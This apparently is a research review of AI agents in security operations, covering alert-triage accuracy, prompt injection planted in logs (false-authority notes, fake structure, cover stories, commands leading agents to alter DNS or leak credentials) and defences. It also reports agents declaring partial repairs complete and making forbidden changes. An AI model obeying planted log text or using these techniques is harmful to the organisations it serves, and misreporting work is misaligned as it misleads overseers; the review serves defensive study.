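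Asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. One method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. With the first method, the agent usually changed its verdict without finding new evidence. A second look by the same agent is therefore unlikely to be a good substitute for an analyst's review.

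Agents also sometimes mistake harmless activity for attacks. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the same false alarms over suspicious-looking names and bursts of activity. One of Tsegai's agents interpreted seven successful logins in three minutes as an intrusion, although a mail program reconnecting was the more likely cause.

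Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent to avoid these errors. One part gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second part sees the evidence but not the reasoning, and looks for faults in the verdict. A third part decides, and may dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or that the search was thorough. With the same GPT-4.1 model, this agent missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the five standard methods.

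The improvement is large, but the test was easier than it sounds. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. A one-line script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, while the new agent missed seven. So the standard methods failed on alerts that a script could have sorted, and the new agent's score is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks that look like everyday work. Its designers had also adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. In a second recording from the same collection, the agent caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

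### A current model that closes alerts

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a November test of Google's Gemini 4 at a simulated company of 200 people, which Canale based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Conventional software raised the alerts. Gemini 4 read each one, along with up to 25 of the log records behind it, and could close it. It cut false alarms from about 33 a day to three. But it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the software had detected (31%), which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. A cheaper Gemini model did the same for 17 of the 39 (44%).

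Canale greatly reduced this loss by limiting what the model could close. In his full system, improved detection software sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 90%. Over three simulations, the software detected 127 attacks. Only 25 of them depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and Gemini 4 lost none of those. False alarms still fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, Gemini 4 lost four of the 23 attacks that depended on it. Limiting what the model can close does not help when an attack never raises an alert, and the full system found only 17% of attacks of types for which nobody had tuned the detection rules, compared with 88% of attacks of familiar types.

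Training a model on past alerts may also make it worse at judging new types of attack. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts from the simulation but left out ten types of attack. After one round of training on correct answers, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about the omitted types. He then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score, and the share rose in all six attempts, to between 43% and 86%. A second round of training on correct answers, instead of reinforcement learning, reduced the share to 13%.

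The scoring may explain the rise. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and sending it for review earned 0. Closing a real attack lost 1 point and sending it for review earned 0.5. If *p* is again the chance that the alert is real, closing earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, and review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is below 40%, and few security managers would knowingly accept a rule that closes alerts with a 39% chance of being real. Canale treats the scoring explanation as a hypothesis, because raising the penalty fivefold had mixed results.

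His evidence is a useful check on a current model, but it comes from one researcher's simulation of about 49 attacks a day on 200 people. The simulation also logged every system's activity, which few companies manage to do.

### Perfect scores on small tests

A triage agent described in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) made no mistakes on a test of only six alerts, which were invented textbook cases such as password guessing and a file already known to be malicious. A set of fixed rules did nearly as well, missing one attack. An agent that gets 39% of alerts wrong would still judge six in a row correctly about one time in 20. A perfect score on 15 scenarios is better evidence, but an agent with an 18% error rate would also achieve that about one time in 20.

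A high accuracy figure can mislead even when the test is large. SecurityBrief US reported a claim that the security company Simbian had reached 95% accuracy in customers' live systems by surrounding the models with other software. Accuracy counts harmless alerts and real ones together. In the earlier illustration, with 50 real attacks among 10,000 alerts, an agent that dismissed every alert would be 99.5% accurate. A buyer needs to know both the share of attacks the agent misses and the share of harmless alerts it misjudges.

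### Why logs are an unusual place for planted text

Attackers write part of the telemetry that an agent in a SOC reads, so they can plant misleading text through the attack itself. Someone who probes a website for a weakness can put the intrusion attempt and the planted text in the same request without extra effort. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection against an office assistant has to get a document or web page in front of it, and the user may never open that document or page.

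Defenders can't simply keep such text away from the agent, because it is often evidence of the attack. The log field that contains the planted text may also hold the only sign of what the attacker was trying to do, so a filter that removed everything suspicious could hide the attack.

Besides ways to hide an attack, *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's presentation at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes decoy investigations that waste the agent's time and text that prevents it from reaching any conclusion.

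### Forty-eight tests of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well text planted in logs misleads one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They assumed an attacker who can send traffic to a company's public servers and suspects that a model reads the logs, but has never seen the model's instructions. For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one field of every malicious entry. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted the planted text as successful if the model labelled a malicious entry as benign, wrote a summary that hid or played down the attack, or recommended doing nothing.

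Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of planted text. The first was direct commands to the model to disregard its instructions. The second was false claims of authority, written as notes from the company's own security staff. The third imitated structure, so that the log entry appeared to end and an official verdict appeared to follow. The fourth was commands disguised as encoded data.

They tried each class against four arrangements of the model's input and output:

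- No defence: the model received the raw log entry and a brief description of its job.
- Marking: labels surrounded each field, and the instructions said that the contents were untrusted data.
- Filtering: in addition to marking, a program removed phrases that looked like planted instructions.
- Fixed output: in addition to marking, the model's answer had to be one of a few permitted labels or prewritten sentences.

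The three tasks brought the total to 48 combinations. Disguised commands never worked. Direct commands never changed a label, but they affected up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. The other two classes succeeded far more often.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Marking | Filtering | Fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
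| Summary | false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all tasks | all four classes | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Fixed output had the lowest average, but false authority changed labels more often with it than with marking alone (33% against 15%). Each test had 120 malicious entries, so a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The difference between marking and filtering (22%) is small enough to be chance. A fixed list of answers prevents the model from repeating the attacker's words, but the model still reads the false claim before it picks an answer.

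The averages understate the danger because half of the attacks they include hardly ever worked, and a sensible attacker would not use those. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average success rate falls from about 50% with no defence to 24% with fixed output. An attacker who knew which class of attack suited each task would still have succeeded with 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

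Summaries are easier to distort than labels because the model also has to choose which facts matter and how serious to make them sound. A summary can therefore mislead the reader even if every sentence in it is true. In the test where imitated structure distorted 96% of summaries, none of them contained an explicit false label. The model left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. Software that scanned the summaries for the word "benign" would have caught almost none of these distortions. An analyst might also have missed them, since people read summaries to avoid reading the log.

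Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that used earlier research on prompt injection to predict the results. It predicted that direct commands would change 92% of labels when there was no defence, but they changed none. Its predictions were wrong by 22 to 30 percentage points on average, depending on the task, though it was almost right on one figure, the share of summaries distorted by imitated structure with no defence (95%). The earlier research had found direct commands effective, but developers have since trained models to resist those well-known phrases. An organisation that relied on old studies might therefore have prepared for direct commands and neglected false notes, which still work.

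The experiment's rates may be too high for a current agent. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model when it came out in 2024, and stronger ones have replaced it. Pandey and Bhujang invented the log entries, whereas real logging software may cut off or alter planted text before a model sees it. The model also judged entries one at a time and could not look anything up, so it could not discover that a claim of approval was false. But the rates may instead be too low, because the attacker had one attempt with fixed wording and never learned whether it had worked.

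### Whether the planted text reaches the model

A SOC holds far more log entries than a model can read at once, so many tools first search for the entries most relevant to the analyst's question and show the model only those. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested how this search affects the attack. The model had to summarise signs of intrusion, and the planted text tried to make the summary direct the analyst to the attacker's email address. Five small open models, all from 2024 or earlier, completed 2,250 runs in total, and the attack succeeded in 362 (16.1%).

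The attack's success rate varied widely with the number of log entries the system held. With ten entries, one of them poisoned, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs. With 50, the search found the poisoned entry every time, but the models never obeyed it. With 100, the search never found it, so the models' resistance wasn't tested. A vendor could report a 0% success rate in both of the larger cases. Testers should therefore record whether the planted text reached the model as well as whether the attack succeeded.

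Large volumes of logs are not a dependable defence. Analysts normally narrow a search to one machine and one hour, which may leave the model with about ten entries, and at that size a single poisoned entry had a 60% success rate. Repeating the poisoned entry raised the success rate to 14% among 50 other entries, but lowered it to 14% among ten. Qwen 2.5 7B followed the planted text in every run with ten entries and a single poisoned one, while the attack's success rate against Phi-3 Mini averaged 2.4% across all conditions. The project warns that a model may resist because it is poor at following instructions in general, which would also make it a poor analyst.

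### Tests on newer models and with persistent attackers

Nobody appears to have repeated all 48 of Pandey and Bhujang's combinations on a current leading model. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest large study. It tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. Without defences, the planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. This is about three times Pandey and Bhujang's average, but that average includes the two classes of text that rarely worked, and the studies counted success differently. Karanjai and colleagues tried to create false alarms and extract information as well as hide attacks.

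With input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks combined, 8.4% of the attacks still succeeded. An attacker can send many requests, and if each had an independent 8.4% chance of success, eight would give about an even chance that at least one succeeded. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, because a model that resists a certain text once will often resist it again.

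Results for one model are a poor guide to another. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found that agents that can execute commands obeyed planted text at rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Canale's tests on Gemini 4 support the finding that direct commands have become ineffective. None of his fixed commands made it close an alert, and the cheaper Gemini model closed only one because of them. However, one of the two tests gave Gemini 4 only seven entries with planted text. Text that worked a third of the time would still fail on all seven in about one such test out of 17.

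He then tested an adaptive attacker, a second model that wrote text for the fields an intruder controls, learned whether the alert had closed, and tried again. The successful texts passed off the intrusion as approved maintenance or a routine check, rather than giving instructions. The cheaper model closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any planted text. The attacker got it to close 22% of the rest at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 cases without any planted text. The attacker got it to close four of the other 24 at the first attempt and no more in three further attempts.

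Marking a field as untrusted data does little against a cover story, because the story is itself data, though false. Filters that look for commands will probably miss it too. The attacker still risks being caught, because more than 80% of the attempts made the model call the case malicious, and a series of odd explanations from one account is itself suspicious.

Real intruders seldom learn whether an alert has been closed, so allowing eight attempts with feedback may give the attacker an unrealistic advantage. But intruders could buy the same product as the defender and practise on it at leisure. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) makes this argument about tools for examining seized computers. Its demonstrations used one small model, and the paper says they "provide no measurement" of how often the method works.

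A cover story fails if somebody checks it against a record the intruder cannot write to, such as the company's actual list of approved maintenance. Evidence from other machines can also defeat it. In a test of Canale's full system, his adaptive attacker targeted one alert from each of seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed two of those alerts, but analysts still heard of all seven attacks because each had set off another alert that the attacker could not alter.

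## Experiments on what agents do when they can change systems

Besides misjudging alerts, an agent that can change systems may break something that was working, report a repair it hasn't completed, or make a change that an attacker wants. Researchers have measured all of these errors on test systems. Those that occur without an attacker matter as much as the rest, because an organisation would face them every day.

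### Repairs with no attacker present

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 repair tasks, in 3,000 attempts. The faults were ordinary breakdowns rather than intrusions. Each agent had an hour to repair a running copy of a business application, such as an online shop, while simulated customers kept using it. An attempt passed only if the service recovered and the repair was safe, meaning it survived a restart, left protected data alone and changed nothing outside the task.

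OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The other eight models passed between 26% and 44%. Fu and colleagues designed the tasks around known weaknesses of leading models, so agents would probably do better on everyday faults.

In 448 of the 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change, usually in a different part of the application from the fault. The agents' permissions were narrow but still allowed these changes. The agents may not have known that the settings were off limits, because the instructions contained only the minimum needed for the task. In 782 failures, the repair stopped working when the service restarted or the original trigger occurred again.

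An agent's own report of success was weak evidence. On tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts, and declared the job complete in 549 of those attempts.

Agents that made every change in the reference solution still failed 41% of the time. In about half of those failures, the agent stopped while the service was unhealthy, for instance because a backlog of work had not cleared. Nearly all the others broke a safety condition, sometimes because the agent altered a setting again after fixing it. For the eight models with five comparable reasoning settings, the highest raised the pass rate by only 4.6 percentage points over the lowest and more than doubled the cost. Watching the service for a while after the agent finishes would probably catch more of these failures than paying for more reasoning.

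Agents also often fail to repair faults they have found. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a longer test on other models, agents mostly acted on the right service but repaired almost nothing. One agent aimed 44 of its 46 actions at faults that remained at the end. Fu and colleagues cite another test in which between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. A vendor's accuracy figure for judging alerts is therefore weak evidence of how well the same product repairs faults. In a third test that Fu and colleagues cite, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, while the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

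### Fixes written by AI

Most organisations install fixes from software makers, but they have to repair the software they developed themselves. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave 112 real bugs from open-source projects to three generations of Claude to fix. After the model had patched a bug, they tried to trigger the flaw again, ran the project's existing tests to check that working functions still worked, and then ran a test that the project's developers had written for their own fix of the same bug.

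| Model | Flaw no longer triggers | Existing tests pass | Developers' test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's fixes stopped the flaw from triggering nine times out of ten and failed the existing tests in six of the 112 cases. But about a third of the fixes that stopped the flaw from triggering failed the developers' test. Le and colleagues describe a PHP function that crashed on certain mixtures of input types. A fix that rejects every mixture stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it also rejects combinations of numbers and text that the function is supposed to accept. Some of the other failures may be less serious, since a developer's test can reflect one person's design choices.

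The figures help to estimate *q*, the chance that an untested fix breaks something that testing would have caught. For Opus 4.7 it was about 5.4%. An untested fix can prevent an attack only if it works, and 90.2% of them did. If a broken function and a successful attack would do equal damage, skipping the tests is better only when the chance of an attack during testing is above 5.4/90.2, or about 6%. Le and colleagues chose projects that they could build and test in under half an hour, and few flaws have close to a 6% chance of being attacked in that time. Automated tests are therefore worth running even under a three-day deadline. Fixes that pass the existing tests but are still wrong are a harder problem, because finding them takes a new test or a person who knows what the software is for.

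Opus 4.7 is no longer among the strongest models. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review by researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, reports results for some newer ones. On a different collection of real flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed between 81% and 84%, and the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%. In real projects, maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one programme that uses AI. The review found that researchers had measured the repair of flaws less thoroughly than their discovery.

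The most favourable figure comes from OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, which describes how the company's agents find and fix flaws in its own systems. OpenAI rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes. However, OpenAI sells the models involved, and the figure reflects checks as well as the agents' fixes. The agents tested proposed fixes against running services in isolated copies of the systems, and people reviewed consequential changes. A rollback also happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides to reverse the fix, so a much higher share of the fixes could fail a developer's test. The figure is still good evidence that a well-equipped company can use AI-written fixes without constant breakage.

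People's fixes are imperfect too. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Opus 4.7 left the flaw in place in just under 10% of cases. The two studies measured this differently, but the gap is too small to justify rejecting AI-written fixes that go through the same review as human-written ones.

### Commands planted in logs

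Shah's LogJack, run in April 2026, tested whether agents carry out commands that an attacker has planted in cloud logs. Eight models acted as assistants investigating faults and could issue commands, which Shah's software intercepted before they took effect. Each model saw 32 attack texts five times each, for 160 trials per model. Most of the planted commands would have given the attacker more access, sent out data or run the attacker's program. Each model also had 50 trials on ten harmless logs, which contained realistic errors. Some of these logs also listed the commands people had used to resolve a past incident.

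The ordinary instructions allowed the model to run commands to investigate and fix problems. In a second version, Shah told it to report its findings and not to execute any fixes. The table shows the share of trials in which each model issued the exact planted command or any command that Shah's software classed as dangerous.

| Model | Planted command | Planted command, told not to execute fixes | Any dangerous command, attack logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
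|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last two columns show results under the ordinary instructions. The attack almost never worked on seven of the models when they were told not to execute fixes, but Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials. An organisation that relies on such an instruction has to know that its own model follows it.

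Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none of the planted commands in 160 trials. If the trials were independent, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 2.3%. An attacker who succeeded at that rate would still have about an even chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. But the trials were not fully independent. If all five trials of each text always ended the same way, there would effectively be only 32 trials, and the upper limit would be about 11%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who rewrites the text after every failure, or to dangerous commands that Sonnet comes up with by itself.

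Sonnet issued such commands in 19% of the attack trials, although it flagged the planted text in 72% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 80% and issued a dangerous command in 16%. Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. The totals alone don't prove this, because Sonnet's 115 flagged trials and 31 dangerous ones could all be different trials among the 160. In one clearer case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a text as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to the attacker, but issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. An agent that warns of an attack may therefore still have changed the system.

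### Dangerous commands on harmless logs

The harmless logs help separate the effect of an attack from plain error. GPT-4o issued a dangerous command in 2% of harmless trials and 62.5% of attack trials, so the attack caused nearly all its dangerous commands. Llama issued a dangerous command in 44% of harmless trials, and the planted text made it do so more often.

Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs (18%) than on attack logs (15.6%). With only 50 harmless trials, its true rate on harmless logs could be from about 9% to 31%, so the difference could be due to chance. Opus sometimes obeyed the attacks, but there is no sign that they made it more dangerous overall. Someone who tested it only on attack logs might blame the attacker for mistakes it would have made anyway.

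Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in its 50 harmless trials, which suggests that the planted text influenced it but did not control it. However, the attack logs may also have described faults that called for more drastic repairs. Shah's software identified dangerous commands by patterns, such as changes to access rights, and nobody had checked its accuracy, so some of the commands it counted may have been reasonable.

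### False explanations for a fault

An attacker can also plant a false explanation of a fault, so that a harmful repair looks right. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), tested this on agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems, work known as AIOps. The attacker had no account on the system and did not know which model the agent used. The attacker made the application log errors containing text that named a plausible but wrong cause and suggested a matching repair. In most of the trials, the same errors raised the alert that started the agent.

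Each suggested repair would have weakened the system by adding an untrusted source of software, going back to a version with a known flaw, or loosening a security setting. Agents using GPT-4o chose the attacker's repair in 96% of trials, and agents using GPT-4.1 did so in 84%. The average over 180 trials was 90%. An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the repair, even if the agent did not carry it out.

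Pasquini and colleagues also planted ten ordinary prompt injections, such as commands to ignore all previous instructions. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the trials. Pandey and Bhujang and Canale likewise found that models that ignore blunt commands still accept false accounts of events.

The agents had up to 35 steps to search the logs and run commands, so they could have checked these explanations, but they usually accepted them. Sometimes they made an explanation more convincing by adding true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. A person asked to approve the repair would then see accurate facts about the system next to a false cause, and might well agree.

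The applications in the test had no real fault, which made the attack easier in one respect. In a real breakdown, evidence of the true cause would compete with the planted explanation. Both models were also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024).

Newer models resist planted commands better, at least in office work. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 935 attacks in settings such as email and banking. With no added defence, the planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of cases. This result is little evidence of how models handle false explanations, which contain no obvious instruction, and the paper treats false data as the more realistic threat. In Canale's November test, cover stories still got Gemini 4 to close a few real alerts, but he did not test whether they would get it to make a harmful repair. The 90% rate is probably too high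 for a current agent, though these tests don't show by how much.

### Filters that look for planted text

Guardrails are separate filters that check what goes into or comes out of an AI system. Shah ran the 32 attack texts through four of them. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one and Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source filter from the company ProtectAI detected one and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. Amazon's Bedrock filter did not inspect the results that tools return to an agent, so it never examined the logs.

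Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with false explanations. Microsoft's filter and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 detected none of them, and DataSentinel, a method from academic research, detected 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm, but this means little for the first two because they never raised any alarms.

The filters detected Shah's texts when they were presented without the surrounding log. Shah explains that developers train such filters mainly on blunt commands, and that timestamps, service names and error messages make planted text look like routine records. A vendor's detection rate for chat messages may therefore be of little use to a SOC. A buyer can test the filter by placing harmless phrases in the organisation's own logs.

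### Masking what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, hides from the agent everything that an outsider could have written, without checking whether it is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends the application many requests containing a harmless marker and records where the marker appears in the telemetry. It then builds a template for each type of record that contained the marker. When the agent reads the logs, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of the fields where the marker appeared with neutral labels, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to sign in 50 times, though not the name that user typed. People can still read the original logs.

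With AIOpsShield in place, none of the earlier attacks succeeded, and the agent remained about as useful. On 12 tasks with no attacker, each run three times, it succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it.

The perfect result was almost inevitable. AIOpsShield finds the fields to mask with the same program that carried out the attack, so it would mask almost any field the program could reach. A real attacker might find a field that the program missed, and a software update might add one after the templates were made. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that developers use their knowledge of the application to add missed entry points. They also acknowledge that templates may fail on records with no regular structure, and that masking does not help if attackers reach the agent by another route, such as a tool they have tampered with.

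Masking creates a more basic problem in a SOC because, in an intrusion, text typed by an outsider is often evidence. An agent that sees only a label in place of that text cannot tell an attempted break-in from a spelling mistake. Masking does little harm with the kinds of fault in the usefulness test, such as a wrong port number or a missing database user, because the agent can solve them without reading anything an outsider typed. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security agents as well, but they did not test their defence on security work.

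A SOC could still mask records only for the agent that can change systems. A separate agent, which can only report, would read the full records and choose a verdict from a short list. The agent that can change systems would see only that verdict and the masked records. An attacker could still deceive the reporting agent, as the tests of labels showed, but the attacker's suggested repair would never reach the agent that can change systems. These experiments did not test this arrangement.

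### Limiting what the agent can do

Shah recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs, so that an agent assigned to investigate can read logs but change nothing. Shah did not measure the benefit, but an agent with no means of changing access rights cannot change them, whatever an attacker writes. The instruction not to execute fixes is much weaker because it leaves the tools in place, which is how Llama could go on issuing planted commands. A read-only agent can still recommend the attacker's fix to someone who then carries it out.

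Shah also recommends having a separate program check each command before it runs. The program would allow commands that only read data, ask a person about those that change something, and block the riskiest, such as changes to access rights. Shah expects this to stop most of the LogJack attacks, since their commands contain recognisable patterns, but gives no success rate. The attacks by Pasquini and colleagues would be harder to catch this way, because changing a software version or a setting is normal repair work, and the command may look the same whether the reason for it is true or false. The program would have to refer most repairs to a person, who would need independent evidence of the cause.

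In Incident-Arena, 448 failures involved forbidden changes, which shows how hard it is to set narrow enough limits on agents. An agent allowed to change one database setting can often change neighbouring ones too. Of the 439 cases with a detailed record, 57 involved the correct setting but a value outside the permitted range. Preventing those would require restricting the values an agent can enter as well as the settings it can access.

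Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 ways of protecting systems now that AI can find flaws by itself. They rated least privilege as weakly supported because they found only practitioners' advice and no measured outcomes. The rating reflects a gap in the research and doesn't mean that least privilege fails. Taking away a permission prevents the actions that depended on it. But nobody has measured how much useful work the agent can still do afterwards, which an organisation would need to know before deciding how much access to give it.

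## Demonstrations against security products and the agent's own access

Some researchers build an attack and show it working, usually at a conference or in a blog post. One success proves that a failure is possible in a given product, version and configuration, but not how often it would happen, because the presenters choose the set-up and may have tried many texts before one worked. Unlike experiments such as LogJack, where Shah's software intercepted commands before they took effect, a demonstration can follow an attack through to the damage, which depends heavily on the agent's permissions.

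### Log summaries that name the wrong computer

In September 2025, a researcher at SpiderLabs, part of the security company LevelBlue, tried to mislead assistants that summarise logs. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three scenarios, each with a different, unnamed model. None of the attacks needed a valid account.

In the first scenario, a visitor to a web server planted text in the logged request, which made the summary give a false network address for the visitor. In the second, text in the user name of a failed remote login had the same effect. The third scenario used a failed Windows sign-in. The summary gave a false address and named a payroll computer as the source, and the model advised the analyst to look into the false address. An analyst who followed that advice might investigate the payroll computer while the intruder worked elsewhere.

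The assistants were simple ones the researcher had set up with a two-sentence job description. LevelBlue reports successes but no success rate. The planted texts were direct commands, which had little effect in most of the 2026 experiments. The log entries still contained the true address next to the planted text, so an analyst who opened them would have seen both.

LevelBlue at first withheld the third scenario while it dealt with a vendor. Neaves disclosed in *Scenario 3* (January 2026) that the vendor was Microsoft. He had asked Microsoft about Windows, not an AI product. Documentation limited user names to 20 characters, but the Windows log kept all 120 characters that he typed in that field, and another 120 in the field for the account's domain. Microsoft's security response centre decided that this did not meet the threshold for immediate servicing under its "bug bar", the published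 criteria it uses to rank flaws.

That decision is defensible, because a log should record what someone typed, and a shorter field would leave less room for planted text but wouldn't keep it out. However, the decision is not evidence that Microsoft's own AI assistants would resist such text.

### GhostJacking

The SpiderLabs assistants could only mislead their readers, but the agents in the GhostJacking attack changed systems and ran programs. The Israeli startup Tenet Security presented the attack at the DEF CON conference on 9 August 2026. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so it benefits when companies worry about them.

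Tenet demonstrated the attack with three widely used services. Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic, Datadog monitors how systems are running, and Sentry collects software error reports. In each case, an outsider could get text into a record stored with the service's other data. When someone at the company asked an agent to investigate the problem, the agent mistook the outsider's text for a finding or a recommended repair.

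In the Cloudflare demonstration, the firewall correctly blocked a hostile request and logged it word for word. The agent that reviewed the log also had permission to change the company's Cloudflare settings. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the agent altered the company's DNS records, which direct browsers and mail servers to the company's computers. An attacker could then have received the company's web traffic and email. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that the agent also described the issue as resolved, which would have given the analyst a reason to stop looking.

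In the Datadog attack, a false alert led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run the attacker's command and give away cloud credentials. In the Sentry attack, Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read a false error report and presented the attacker's proposed repair as its own conclusion. A coding agent then trusted that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. A second agent is therefore no safeguard if it sees only the first agent's conclusion, and it may even make the false repair look better supported.

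Tenet says the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, which SC Media reports was running the model Sonnet 4.6. If that means nine successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and Tenet's figure may not apply to them. In Shah's LogJack, Sonnet 4.6 issued none of the planted commands. The two results are compatible because the texts, tools and tasks differed, and a low rate on one researcher's texts is weak evidence about the rate on another's. Tenet also reports a laboratory test in which one AI session learned from another session's refusals what wording that session would accept.

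### How many companies are exposed

Published figures for exposure vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes half of the Fortune 500 as vulnerable. It also reports that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, which is probably where the claim comes from. But a Cloudflare customer is exposed to the Cloudflare attack only if it also has an agent that can read the logs and change the settings. SC Media gives a much smaller but better-supported figure of at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. The true number may be higher, since Tenet can see only part of a company's set-up from outside.

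Nobody has confirmed that criminals have used GhostJacking. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests, with no verified damage to customers. PointGuard sells controls for AI agents, so it would have little reason to play down the danger.

Tenet Security's earlier *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) describes an attack through Sentry alone, which the company called Agentjacking. More than 100 agents acted on false error reports in what Tenet describes as controlled testing. It also reports "confirmed agent execution at organizations" ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. This suggests that some of the agents were in ordinary use and that the vulnerable combination of tools exists outside the laboratory, but it is not evidence that anyone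 has used the combination to do harm.

The lack of known victims is also weaker evidence than it would be for most attacks, because a deceived agent uses access that the company gave it. A company would probably soon notice that its website had moved, but it might never connect a stolen cloud password with an error report that an agent had read weeks earlier.

### Replies from the vendors

Tenet reported its findings to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. It says everything fixable was fixed before the talk, and that the platforms acknowledge they cannot remove the underlying problem on their side. SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine quote no reply from any of the three companies, so the companies' position is known mainly through Tenet.

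Callahan (2026) reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry heard of the attack on 3 June and had added a filter for one particular text by 12 June. Sentry reportedly declined to change how the platform works, calling such a fix "technically not defensible". Tenet objected that a filter like this stops only one wording of the attack. The article appeared on Forkast, a news site that seems to use AI writers, so it is a weak source for a quotation.

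Sentry and Tenet disagree less than their statements suggest. Sentry's service accepts error reports from the public because the errors occur in strangers' browsers, and it can't easily tell false reports from true ones. Tenet accepted in its August statement that the platforms cannot close the gap. The remaining question is what the agent's owner should do.

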